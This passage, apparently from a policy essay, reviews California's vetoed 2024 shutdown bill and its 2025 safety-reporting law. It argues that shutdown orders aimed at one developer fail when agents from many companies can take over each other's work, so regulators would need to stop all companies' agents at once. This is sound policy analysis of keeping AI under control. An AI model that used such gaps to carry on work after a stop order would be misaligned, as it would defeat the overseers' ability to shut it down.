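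California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A law he signed in 2025 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to be able to shut their models down.

These measures suit a single agent better than a network, because they rely on a developer or provider that can carry out the order. If agents from 50 companies could replace one another, any one company might obey an order to stop its agents, and agents from the other 49 could take over the work. A regulator would need the power to stop all 50 companies' agents at once, as an exchange can stop all its traders. It would also need a plan for which services had to keep running.
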